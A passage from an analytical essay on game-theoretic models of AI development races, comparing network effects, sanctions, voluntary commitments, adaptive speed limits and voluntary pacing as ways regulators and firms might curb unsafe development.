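The payoffs may again explain the difference. In this late race, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one against either kind of rival, largely because customers reject the unsafe one's products 60% of the time. Developers take beneficial risks only because successful unsafe hubs keep their neighbours unsafe, and one hub that always develops safely can break that pattern. In the early race at a 50% risk, unsafe development earns more against either kind of rival, so one safe hub is not enough to overcome the incentive.

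Controlling hubs works fairly well in an early race, whether the risk is 50% or 10%, but it can do a lot of harm in a late race with a low risk, so a regulator cannot safely apply it to every race. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that this harm might be smaller if developers copied their rival's last move, but their simulations did not include such developers.

In early races, too few safe hubs also cannot determine the outcome, however attractive they are to imitate. In one set of simulations, Cimpeanu and colleagues made only a tenth of the hubs permanently safe, then either made those hubs faster or raised their payoffs by ten million, enough to ensure that any neighbour comparing itself with them would copy them. Neither change did much more than making the hubs safe had done on its own. Higher payoffs seemed to help more when risk was low, and speed when risk was high, but the improvements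 were slight.

### Many prizes or one

The main results depend on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its neighbours. A hub with 60 links takes part in 60 races and can win up to 60 prizes. When the researchers divided each developer's total by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the fully connected population and the lattice. Outcomes improved slightly in the early-race dilemma zone, but part of the late race had more undesirable unsafe development than on the equal networks.

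The example of the two hubs shows why. At a 50% risk, a safe hub whose neighbours are half safe and half unsafe earns 1,584 in total, or 26.4 per link. An unsafe neighbour with two links, one to the hub and one to another unsafe developer, earns 114 in total, or 57 per link. If developers compare totals, the neighbour copies the hub and becomes safe, but if they compare earnings per link, the hub copies the neighbour and becomes unsafe.

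Cimpeanu and colleagues interpret dividing by the number of links as a cost of maintaining them, which reduces wealth inequality. The division can also bring the model closer to a race for transformative AI. If there is only one such prize, a company with 60 rivals still competes for just that one. Dividing by the number of links models this only roughly, but it seems more realistic than multiplying the prize by the number of rivals.

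Adding up payoffs makes more sense for ordinary AI products, because a company that sells translation, coding and medical software takes part in several contests and earns something from each. The study is therefore better evidence that influential companies could spread safe practices across many product markets than that they could calm a contest for one overwhelming prize.

This also weakens another of the study's suggestions, that increasing the network's diversity could offer a way out of the race. Cimpeanu and colleagues mention changing the links between developers, or their access to information, and say that such methods need their own research. But making some developers better connected would not help much unless their payoffs grew with their links. If payoffs did grow, the policy would deliberately make successful companies even more dominant, which would have harms that the model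 leaves out.

### A frontier of a few laboratories

The researchers say they cannot be sure what network connects real AI developers. They have good reason to think it is uneven, since studies of collaboration between firms and between scientists find that some participants have many more links than others. But those networks contain hundreds or thousands of participants, most of whom are not trying to build transformative AI.

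If five large laboratories instead lead the field and each competes with the other four, each has exactly four links, however much they differ in size. This is a small version of the fully connected network, in which Cimpeanu and colleagues found no reduction in the dilemma zone. When they made 10% of the developers in that network always act safely, the rest hardly changed their behaviour. They suggest that such developers could have a significant effect if imitation were more random, but they didn't test this.

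The payoffs suggest that regulating only some of the five laboratories would not be enough. At a 50% risk, a laboratory racing a safe rival earns 75.6 per round if it is unsafe and 51 if it is safe. Even if a rule binds the other four, the fifth would earn 302 per round from its four races by ignoring precautions and 204 by following them. The incentive to be unsafe is stronger if all five compete for one prize. Leaving out income, the one unsafe laboratory could then expect 75 per round, compared with 20 if it developed safely like the others.

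In such a group, regulating the hubs would mean regulating every laboratory at the frontier. That would be a common rule for all the developers in the race, rather than the light intervention on a small minority that the network study describes.

The study could still be useful if the five laboratories are hubs in a wider network. Thousands of smaller developers may compete with them in particular products and copy their methods. A rule for the five might then spread safe practices to companies it does not cover. Han (2022) mentions in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that heavy regulation can be harder on start-ups and leave the market to a few large players. A rule for only the five would avoid this problem. But safe practices would spread only if smaller developers copied the laboratories' precautions as well as their products. In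 the model, copying another developer's strategy always includes copying its precautions.

A visibly careful leader might also influence its rivals directly, since participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to follow their opponent's last choice. This is a reaction to the opponent's choice rather than the opponent's earnings, so a safe laboratory might have influence even while losing money. However, the researchers warn that the association does not establish that one player's move caused the next, and races between two people cannot show whether one careful leader would affect four rivals that are also watching one another.

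*Humans Are More Diverse* used a number of competitors closer to that of a real frontier. AI language models played three to five companies racing for the same final prize. Unsafe development did not rise or fall steadily with the number of competitors. Whether leaders or laggards took more risks depended on the language model and the personality the researchers assigned to it. But some models could recall the rules and still fail to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

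Neither of these experiments tests the network result, and the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their data again assumes that anyone can meet anyone. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds users, regulators and media commentators to the developers, but also assumes that members of each group mix freely. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models for neglecting the social context of AI development. A model that could settle the question would need to include a few laboratories competing for one prize, with many smaller developers, customers and regulators around them.

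## What should a regulator do when it does not know which race it faces?

A regulator that acts early has little evidence about a technology's effects, but one that waits for evidence may no longer be able to do much about them. This is the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

An early race makes the dilemma worse, because the evidence and the prize may arrive at about the same time. The regulator then risks either leaving a dangerous race alone or restraining a fairly harmless one, and it has to compare how much harm each mistake would do.

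### What each mistake costs

These illustrative calculations use the payoffs that Han and colleagues published for an early race of 100 rounds. In that race, unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development and has a 50% chance of being detected in each round. Suppose a regulator believes the risk of disaster is either 50% or 10%, but doesn't know which.

| Payoff per developer per round | Risk is 50% | Risk is 10% |
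|---|---|---|
| With a rule, both develop safely | 51 | 51 |
| Without a rule, both develop unsafely | 38.25 | 68.85 |
| Effect of the rule | +12.75 | −17.85 |

Developers lose more from an unnecessary safety rule (17.85) than from the absence of a needed one (12.75). Enforcing safety therefore benefits them on average only if the probability of the high-risk case is above 58%, or 17.85 / (17.85 + 12.75).

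The regulator can reach the same answer more simply by checking whether its average estimate of the risk is above 33%, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone. Only the average matters because the unsafe payoff falls linearly as the risk rises. A 58% chance of the higher risk, which is 50%, and a 42% chance of the lower one give an average of 33%. If the higher risk were 70% instead, a 39% chance of it would be enough to reach the boundary. This shortcut stops working if some of the possible risks are above 78%, because developers in the model would then become safe without a rule.

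Counting harm to outsiders greatly lowers the threshold for enforcement. Suppose a disaster also causes outsiders a loss equal to the prize. Their expected loss, divided between the two developers, is 37.5 per round of an unsafe race at a 50% risk and 7.5 at a 10% risk. The rule then produces a net gain of 50.25 in the dangerous race and a net loss of only 10.35 in the other, so enforcement is justified if the chance of the high-risk case exceeds 17%. A regulator that puts this chance at 30% should impose the rule if it counts outsiders' losses, but not if it counts only the developers'. Benefits to outsiders from a successful race would raise the threshold again.

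The length of the race may be just as uncertain as the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread through society over decades. In the model, this roughly means that the race is late, in which case a rule designed for an early race would be unnecessary or harmful. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe a related position held by libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who want "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, governments would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself, for instance through voluntary standards.

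A temporary safety rule does little harm if the race is late. In a race of a million rounds with a 10% risk, two safe developers each earn about 0.35 less per round than two unsafe ones. A rule that lapsed after 300 rounds would reduce each one's total payoff by about 105, which is less than each would lose in nine rounds of the dangerous early race without a rule. The regulator would also learn something about the race's length by waiting. If an early race lasts 100 rounds on average and has the same chance of ending after each one, it has only a 5% chance of lasting more than 300, so a race that is still going by then is probably not an early one.

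So Narayanan and Kapoor's view, even if probably correct, supports an expiry date better than it supports having no rule. An expiry date doesn't justify a rule in an early race with low risk, where each round of enforced safety still results in a loss of 17.85. The calculation also assumes that the rule works. Winter and Bullock expect AI to be harder to regulate effectively than earlier technologies, and a rule that raised costs without making anyone safer would be a mistake in every race.

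### Sanctions and rewards

A regulator might avoid some of these problems by choosing a different policy. Since policy in a short race must affect the speed of development, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* tests what happens if safe developers can change their rivals' speed. A punisher slows a rival that ignored precautions in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a rival that followed precautions, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Both actions also slow the developer that takes them.

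Suppose punishment slows both developers by the same amount, σ. If the prize is large and the race lasts many rounds, the published condition for punishers to displace unsafe developers simplifies to about:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2σ)

When σ is zero, this is the usual upper boundary of the dilemma zone, which is 78% at s = 1.5. When σ is 1, the boundary falls to 60%. When σ equals s, it falls to 33% and the dilemma zone disappears, even though punishment then stops both developers completely, so neither can win. Punishers still do better overall because two punishers who meet can share the prize safely, while unsafe developers can win it only against one another and at high risk. Punishment can therefore work even if it hurts the punisher as much as the target.

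But the effect may not last. Once the unsafe developers have gone, safe developers that never punish anyone do just as well as punishers. They can become more common by chance, and unsafe developers can then return. A government that imposed the sanctions would avoid this particular problem, because it isn't competing in the race and can't be displaced when developers copy more successful strategies.

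Over-regulation happens in this model when punishment slows unsafe developers a lot and the punisher only a little. Suppose it cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and an unsafe rival's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins. Safe development then spreads even if the risk is so low that all developers would have gained from rushing. A sanction strong enough to control a dangerous race can therefore do the most damage when the risk is low.

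Rewards don't have this drawback in the simulations. If a reward adds g to the recipient's speed and takes h from the giver's, rewarders displace unsafe developers when:

p_r > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s)

With g at 3, h at 1.5 and s at 1.5, the boundary falls from 78% to 44%. Rewarders remain rare because safe developers that accept help without giving any do better. They still make the population safer, because they displace unsafe developers and then give way to ordinary safe ones. At low risks, unsafe developers in turn displace the ordinary safe ones, so beneficial haste survives.

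The researchers therefore consider rewards safer when the risk is unknown, and sanctions stronger when the risk is known to be high. In most of the dilemma zone, sanctions reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only if they were expensive to give but added much more speed than they cost.

The example also assumes a very large reward. Two rewarders would each move at a speed of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for an unsafe developer, so rivals would have to help one another enough to make working safely faster than cutting corners. If they managed this, the race would also end sooner, leaving less time to make other rules. When the researchers let developers use both rewards and punishments, punishers displaced rewarders and the results resembled those with punishment alone. A regulator that wanted the advantages of rewards would probably have to provide them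 itself.

### Sanctions only for broken promises

Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only developers that break a promise to be safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which two developers decide beforehand whether to commit to safety in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer commits and then ignores precautions, its rival or an outside institution may slow it down. A developer that declines can work unsafely without penalty.

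A typical committed developer takes precautions only if its rival has also committed, so refusing to commit doesn't bring an easy win over a careful rival. With the payoffs used above, two committed developers earn 51 each per round. If either refuses, both work unsafely and earn 38.25 each at a 50% risk, or 68.85 at a 10% risk. Developers therefore do better by committing at the 50% risk and refusing at the 10% risk. These are the right choices, and the regulator doesn't have to know the risk for developers to make them. If the agreement costs nothing to make, committing becomes the better choice at a risk of about 33%, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone.

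Promises alone would not achieve this. At a 50% risk, a developer whose rival keeps the agreement still earns more by breaking it than by keeping it, so the sanction has to remove that gain.

The simulations broadly matched this reasoning. At low risks, developers that openly refused to commit and worked unsafely dominated. Those that committed and punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and at higher risks most developers worked safely without any agreement. When the researchers removed the choice of whether to commit and allowed punishment of all unsafe work, punishment that harmed the punisher little and the punished a lot suppressed beneficial haste in much of the innovation zone. Weaker punishment left much of the dilemma zone unsafe. Institutional sanctions produced a similar pattern, although some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

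The main weakness of voluntary commitment is that developers decide whether to commit based on their own losses. If the harm to outsiders from a disaster would equal the value of the prize, safety is better for society at any risk above about 17%, but developers have a reason to commit only above 33%. Between those figures, they would openly decline, and under the policy this would count as beneficial innovation. To protect the public, a regulator would have to make commitment more attractive, perhaps with a reward, or make it compulsory.

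The study also covers only races between two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger agreements to later work. If an agreement among five developers needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would cancel it. If half of a large population were willing to commit, a committed developer would find four willing partners only about 6% of the time, so it would seldom earn more than the others and few would copy it. Han and colleagues also insist that commitments need enforcement, which would probably require an international institution if the race is global.

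### What a regulator can learn by waiting

The regulator in these models never learns anything, but a real one might, and it could hold the technology back until it does. Economists disagree about whether waiting is wise, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a technology used at full scale brings a benefit of 10 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 20 a year if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 30%. Nobody can reduce its scale once it is in use. The table gives the expected total over two years in two cases. In the first, any danger becomes apparent after one year whether or not people have used the technology. In the second, it becomes apparent after one year only if people have used it.

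| Plan for the first year | Danger appears with time | Danger appears only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 2 | 2 |
| No use at all | 7 | 1 |
| One-tenth of full scale | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Waiting is best if time alone reveals the danger, but worse than going straight to full scale if only use can reveal it. The limited trial does well in both cases, so it would suit a regulator that doesn't know how it will learn about the danger. If people could switch the technology off completely, starting at full scale would yield 8, more than any other plan.

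Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study learning by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses when to adopt a new technology that makes output grow faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the rate at which a dangerous technology would cause its disaster, the estimate changes according to:

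dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Their numerical example begins with μ at 20% and assumes that a dangerous technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, and the damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

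A better technology should spread more slowly in this model because the damage is assumed to grow along with the technology's capabilities. With the 4% discount rate used in the example, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6%, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. A short delay loses little by comparison, because most of the benefits also lie far in the future. This result depends on the damage being large, since faster growth justifies faster adoption if a disaster would cost less than the technology produces. The number of years also depends heavily on the discount rate, so it isn't a forecast for AI.

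Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly when left alone because they ignore part of the social damage. A tax equal to the expected damage each company ignores could correct this, but the government would need a different tax for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage can adopt freely, and the others have to wait until a fixed date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving companies alone if companies ignore part of the damage in every sector. The regulator still has to know which sectors are the most dangerous, but it doesn't need a precise figure for each.

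Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that regulators learn from real use. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner and lets regulators respond more quickly, especially if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside the real world.

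Education also illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Acemoglu and Lensman use it as an example of irreversibility, because schools may be unable to remove language models even after they prove harmful to learning. Both sides can be right, so a regulator might find out about the harm only by allowing something it cannot undo. This favours trials in a few schools over either a ban or national adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work.

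Both models concern how widely people use a technology, and neither includes a race to develop the most capable one first. A regulator could therefore follow both pieces of advice, allowing wide use of existing systems to learn from them while slowing the development of more powerful ones. The regulator would learn less from wide use if the worst dangers appeared only in the more powerful systems.

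A short timeline also weakens the case for waiting to see whether a disaster happens before making a rule. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 8%, but two years reduce it only to about 18%. If transformative AI is two years away, the regulator will have to decide with almost the same information it has now, unless it learns from tests or use.

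Supporters of restraint might answer that courts can punish harm after it happens. In a separate model with two competing lines of research, Gans finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability also doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk beforehand. But in the basic race model, a disaster already wipes out everything the developer has won, leaving nothing for a court to take. Liability would change the developer's choice only if the developer had other assets to lose or had to buy insurance before starting.

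### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model of one company, which decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that it cannot later scale back. The company learns from scaling up and from the passage of time, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It gives relatively more weight to large gains, or relatively less to harm, than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's.

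The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, using only the information it has, and sets the cap for the current period at that level. The company pays nothing at or below the cap and may not exceed it. As new information arrives, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it where it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however it weighs gains against harm within the limits of the model. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, society would also want it to avoid a danger that makes it hold back.

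The regulator would also still choose the adaptive limit at each later date, so the limit doesn't depend on a promise that the regulator may later want to break. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when there is a finite number of technology levels, no other policy with the same worst-case guarantee has this property. By contrast, a government that announces a two-year pause may want to end it early if the technology looks safe, and companies will plan for that possibility.

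A race would weaken the proof, because a company that has learned something worrying may still go up to the cap for fear of losing to a rival. Society would lose the benefit of the company's private caution. But if the cap applied to every developer, the outcome should still be no worse than the regulator's own plan. If it applied to only one, that developer would fall behind. The policy therefore seems to suit an early race of unknown risk quite well, as long as it covers every developer.

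The guarantee covers the regulator's ignorance about the company, but not its mistakes about the technology. To set the cap, the regulator still needs an initial estimate of the danger and some idea of the possible gains and losses. It also needs a way to measure how far each developer has scaled up, which the model assumes it has. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set and enforce them. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a lot. They added that any policy action might still be some way off. An adaptive cap is compatible with that view because it can start too high to restrain anyone.

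### Would rules protect the leading companies?

Critics also argue that regulation protects companies that are already large, a risk Han and colleagues acknowledge in their study of commitments. A large laboratory can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and safety staff over far more income than a small one. If leading companies support a rule, this may be one reason.

In the basic model, having fewer competitors makes the race safer in one respect, because the dilemma zone is narrower. But driving out competitors would be a strange defense of a safety rule, since the survivors could charge more and would have more political power, and the model's payoffs include neither effect.

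It is better to design the rule so that it costs small companies little. Of the policies above, uniform safety requirements are probably the most open to the objection, because every developer has to meet them, however far it is from building transformative AI. A voluntary commitment may also favour large companies if customers or governments come to expect it and only those companies can afford the audits. An adaptive speed limit doesn't restrict developers below the cap, so it would restrain the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up. Smaller companies might still have to prove that they are below the cap, but a regulator could keep that expense down by requiring detailed audits only from developers close to it.

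## Will developers slow down by themselves if the danger is near or the date unknown?

In the basic race model, a disaster ruins the developer that took the risk. A disaster from transformative AI might also ruin that developer's rivals, which would give every company a selfish reason to want the others to be careful. If that reason were strong enough, governments might not need to intervene.

Researchers have modelled whether developers would slow down by themselves when the danger is near or its date is unknown, and their results conflict. This is mostly because they make different assumptions about what a developer can see of its rivals and whether it expects them to keep going regardless of what it does.

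### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team picked a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

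Suppose there are two such enemies, μ is 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by one point. It also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. A win is worth as much as the team's safety level, which is the chance of avoiding disaster, so each team gains by cutting safety until that level falls to 0.5. This leaves a 50% chance of disaster, although both teams know that a disaster would ruin them.

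Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which each team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
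| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

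An unknown date makes a race safer only if it also hides who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI researchers know their resources but not how hard AI is to build, which leaves them effectively ignorant of their own capability. But two laboratories can have no idea when transformative AI will arrive and still see from each other's products that they are level. The formula for public capabilities then gives a safety level near zero, whatever the date. Developers can probably also see more clearly who is ahead as the goal gets closer.

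Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) address the same problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as a study of how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager to support the claims that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when rivals are neck and neck and that it weakens when winning brings a smaller advantage.

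### When two firms pace themselves

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to top speed, and each sees the other's progress.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions. It advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a hazard, which is the chance that a disaster happens in a given short period if none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

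In an invented example, working at top speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20% a year. Safety advances at half of top speed, the firms discount future profit at 50% a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance past the threshold. Both firms start exactly at the threshold and choose whether to race or to "pace", which here means advancing only as fast as safety does.

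Each firm's profit grows 10 percentage points a year faster if both race than if both pace. If the hazard is below 10% a year, both firms therefore do better by racing, and no agreement to pace would last.

If its rival will never slow down, a firm with a small lead can keep both firms safe by slowing down, but only until the rival catches up. During that time it gives up 20 points of profit growth, because it loses half the benefit of its own progress and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone is worthwhile for the leader only if the hazard is above 20%.

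| Hazard per year | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 2.5 | Only racing |
| 15% | 2.2 | 2.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

The values are in years of current profit. In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it, and g is the safe speed as a share of top speed. Where the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

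Between the boundaries, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In a numerical example by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced all along. If the rival had also paced after catching up, the leader would have gained. In this dilemma zone, mutual pacing needs no outside enforcement once both firms expect it.

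A high hazard does not guarantee restraint either. If safety is already far behind, a pause means a long wait, during which profits do not grow and the hazard continues. In the example above, two evenly matched firms prefer to pause at a 15% hazard only if safety would catch up within about six months, and at a 30% hazard only if it would catch up within about 16 months. If catching up would take longer, both keep racing, so voluntary pacing has to begin before the frontier gets too far ahead of safety.

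### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In reality, a company may use an AI model internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a rival can see new capabilities. A firm that stops holding back can then race unseen during the delay, and it has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

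In the middle range of hazards, pacing continues only if the delay is short enough. With the invented figures above, the longest tolerable delay is about 20 months at a hazard of 15%, but only three months at 11%. Above 20%, pacing can continue however long the delay, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the danger.

Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who track a company's research from within. They name METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as a possible example. The delay probably matters more than it does in their model, which assumes that a hidden system creates no risk until its release. A company that uses a dangerous system internally could cause harm before anyone else knows the system exists.

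Openness helps in their model because a team can detect that a rival is speeding up while there is still time to respond. Where teams choose only once, they have no chance to respond, and information shows them only who needs to take risks to win. This difference explains why their advice seems to contradict the finding that ignorance makes races safer. An evaluator might get most of the benefit of openness by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how capable its systems are.

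Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while it shows that the rival is far from finishing. Close to the end, monitoring could instead speed the race up, because a lagging developer that saw its rival about to win might release an unsafe system first.

### What a shorter timeline changes

Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race has no finish line, so an earlier date has no direct equivalent in it. Firms below the safety threshold race towards it even when the danger is near, and even if they intend to pace once they reach the threshold.

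A shorter timeline matters if it means capability advances faster. Fudenberg and Koh set top speed at 1, so doubling it in calendar time has the same effect as halving safety progress, the hazard and the discount rate for each step of capability. The first two changes favour racing. The lower discount rate favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance, because firms then give more weight to the greater dangers ahead.

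If we extend the invented example, the result depends heavily on what else speeds up. As before, the hazards are measured per year and stay constant past the threshold.

| | Pacing becomes possible at | Constant racing stops being an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 10% | 20% |
| Capability twice as fast | 30% | 60% |
| Capability and safety research both twice as fast | 20% | 40% |

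At a hazard of 25%, the original firms would pace without any rule, but firms that developed twice as fast would race, because each year at top speed would bring them twice the commercial gain for the same danger. Even if safety research kept up, they might still race.

The effect is much weaker if the danger grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold. If capability then grows twice as fast, the hazard has to rise only about 22% more steeply before pacing becomes possible, because faster firms also reach serious danger sooner. A short timeline is therefore no reason to expect restraint, but how much it weakens restraint depends on how the danger grows.

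If capability and safety advanced twice as fast, and the hazard and discount rates also doubled, developers would face the same choice between racing and pacing, but everything would happen in half the time. With an original hazard of 15%, the longest tolerable delay in detecting a rival's progress would fall from 20 months to 10, so a company that kept its usual release schedule could make pacing unworkable.

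### Can a larger disaster fail to deter anyone?

Tan models a developer's decision about whether to deploy a powerful system. Suppose two rivals can each deploy at a cost of 10. Deployment has an 80% chance of yielding a prize of 100, which goes entirely to whoever deploys first. Otherwise, it causes a disaster in which each rival loses 500.

Deploying first gives an expected payoff of 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. If the rival deploys first, the developer that waited wins nothing but still bears the same expected loss of 100. Deploying first is therefore 70 better than letting the rival do it, even though its expected payoff is negative. Doubling the harm from the disaster makes the payoffs −130 and −200, and the difference is still 70. The danger doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both payoffs equally.

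Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it covers prizes between 12.5 and 137.5. A planner who counted both developers' losses would deploy only for a prize of at least 262.5. A more damaging disaster widens the region, because it raises the prize needed to justify deployment without changing the prize at which rivals deploy.

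The argument assumes that the rival will deploy if the first developer waits. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −30, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium in the example. Tan treats a rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which developers choose before the race begins and a large enough danger can sustain cooperation.

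A developer in a race that has already started may still be unsure what its rival will do. In the example, waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below 30%. If the loss from the disaster were 1,000 instead of 500, that threshold would rise to 65%. A greater danger therefore encourages restraint, unless the developer is certain that its rival will deploy. This qualifies Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not change the race unless it led to measures such as liability or sharing of the prize.

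Mistrust of a rival's competence can reverse the effect. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival deploy then carries an expected loss of 150 rather than 100, so the developer is more eager to go first, and a larger potential disaster makes it more eager still. If both developers think this way, greater fear of disaster may make them hurry more. Tan cites public statements by the heads of several AI companies as evidence that some of them reason this way.

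### Does doubt about superintelligence favour a pause?

Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic that self-interest will lead to restraint. In their model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every economically relevant field. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

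The outcome also depends on σ, which Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. For two equally capable states and a winner that takes everything, their formulas give these limits:

| σ | Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if C is above | Pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
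| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When C is 1, the states would otherwise be certain to race, but greater uncertainty makes a mutual pause stable if they trust each other. When C is 3, greater uncertainty makes both states pause even without trust. Reducing the winner's advantage also helps. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of the value of winning, the limits in the first row fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

In Roussel and colleagues' model of a race between two states, moderate uncertainty about which state will win widens the range in which a pause is rational. The parameter σ measures this uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, a state that races against an equal that pauses wins 82% of the time, and when σ is 0.2, it wins 68% of the time. Pausing becomes more attractive because cutting corners is less likely to decide the result. Roussel and colleagues conclude that moderate doubt about whether superintelligence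 is feasible has the same effect, but their formulas don't support this because one of the two states always wins, so σ cannot represent a chance that superintelligence is impossible.

In this model, doubt about whether superintelligence can be built would not discourage racing. If there were a 50% chance that nobody could build it, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from catastrophe would both halve, so the limits on C would stay the same. Doubt would discourage racing only if states also had to pay for something, such as data centres, whether or not they succeeded. The model contains no dates, so it does not address an unknown arrival date.

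A large gap between the states creates another difficulty. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one state is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses at any positive C, but the laggard races unless C is above about 3.9, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. A rule or agreement would have to restrain the laggard, which has less to gain from it.

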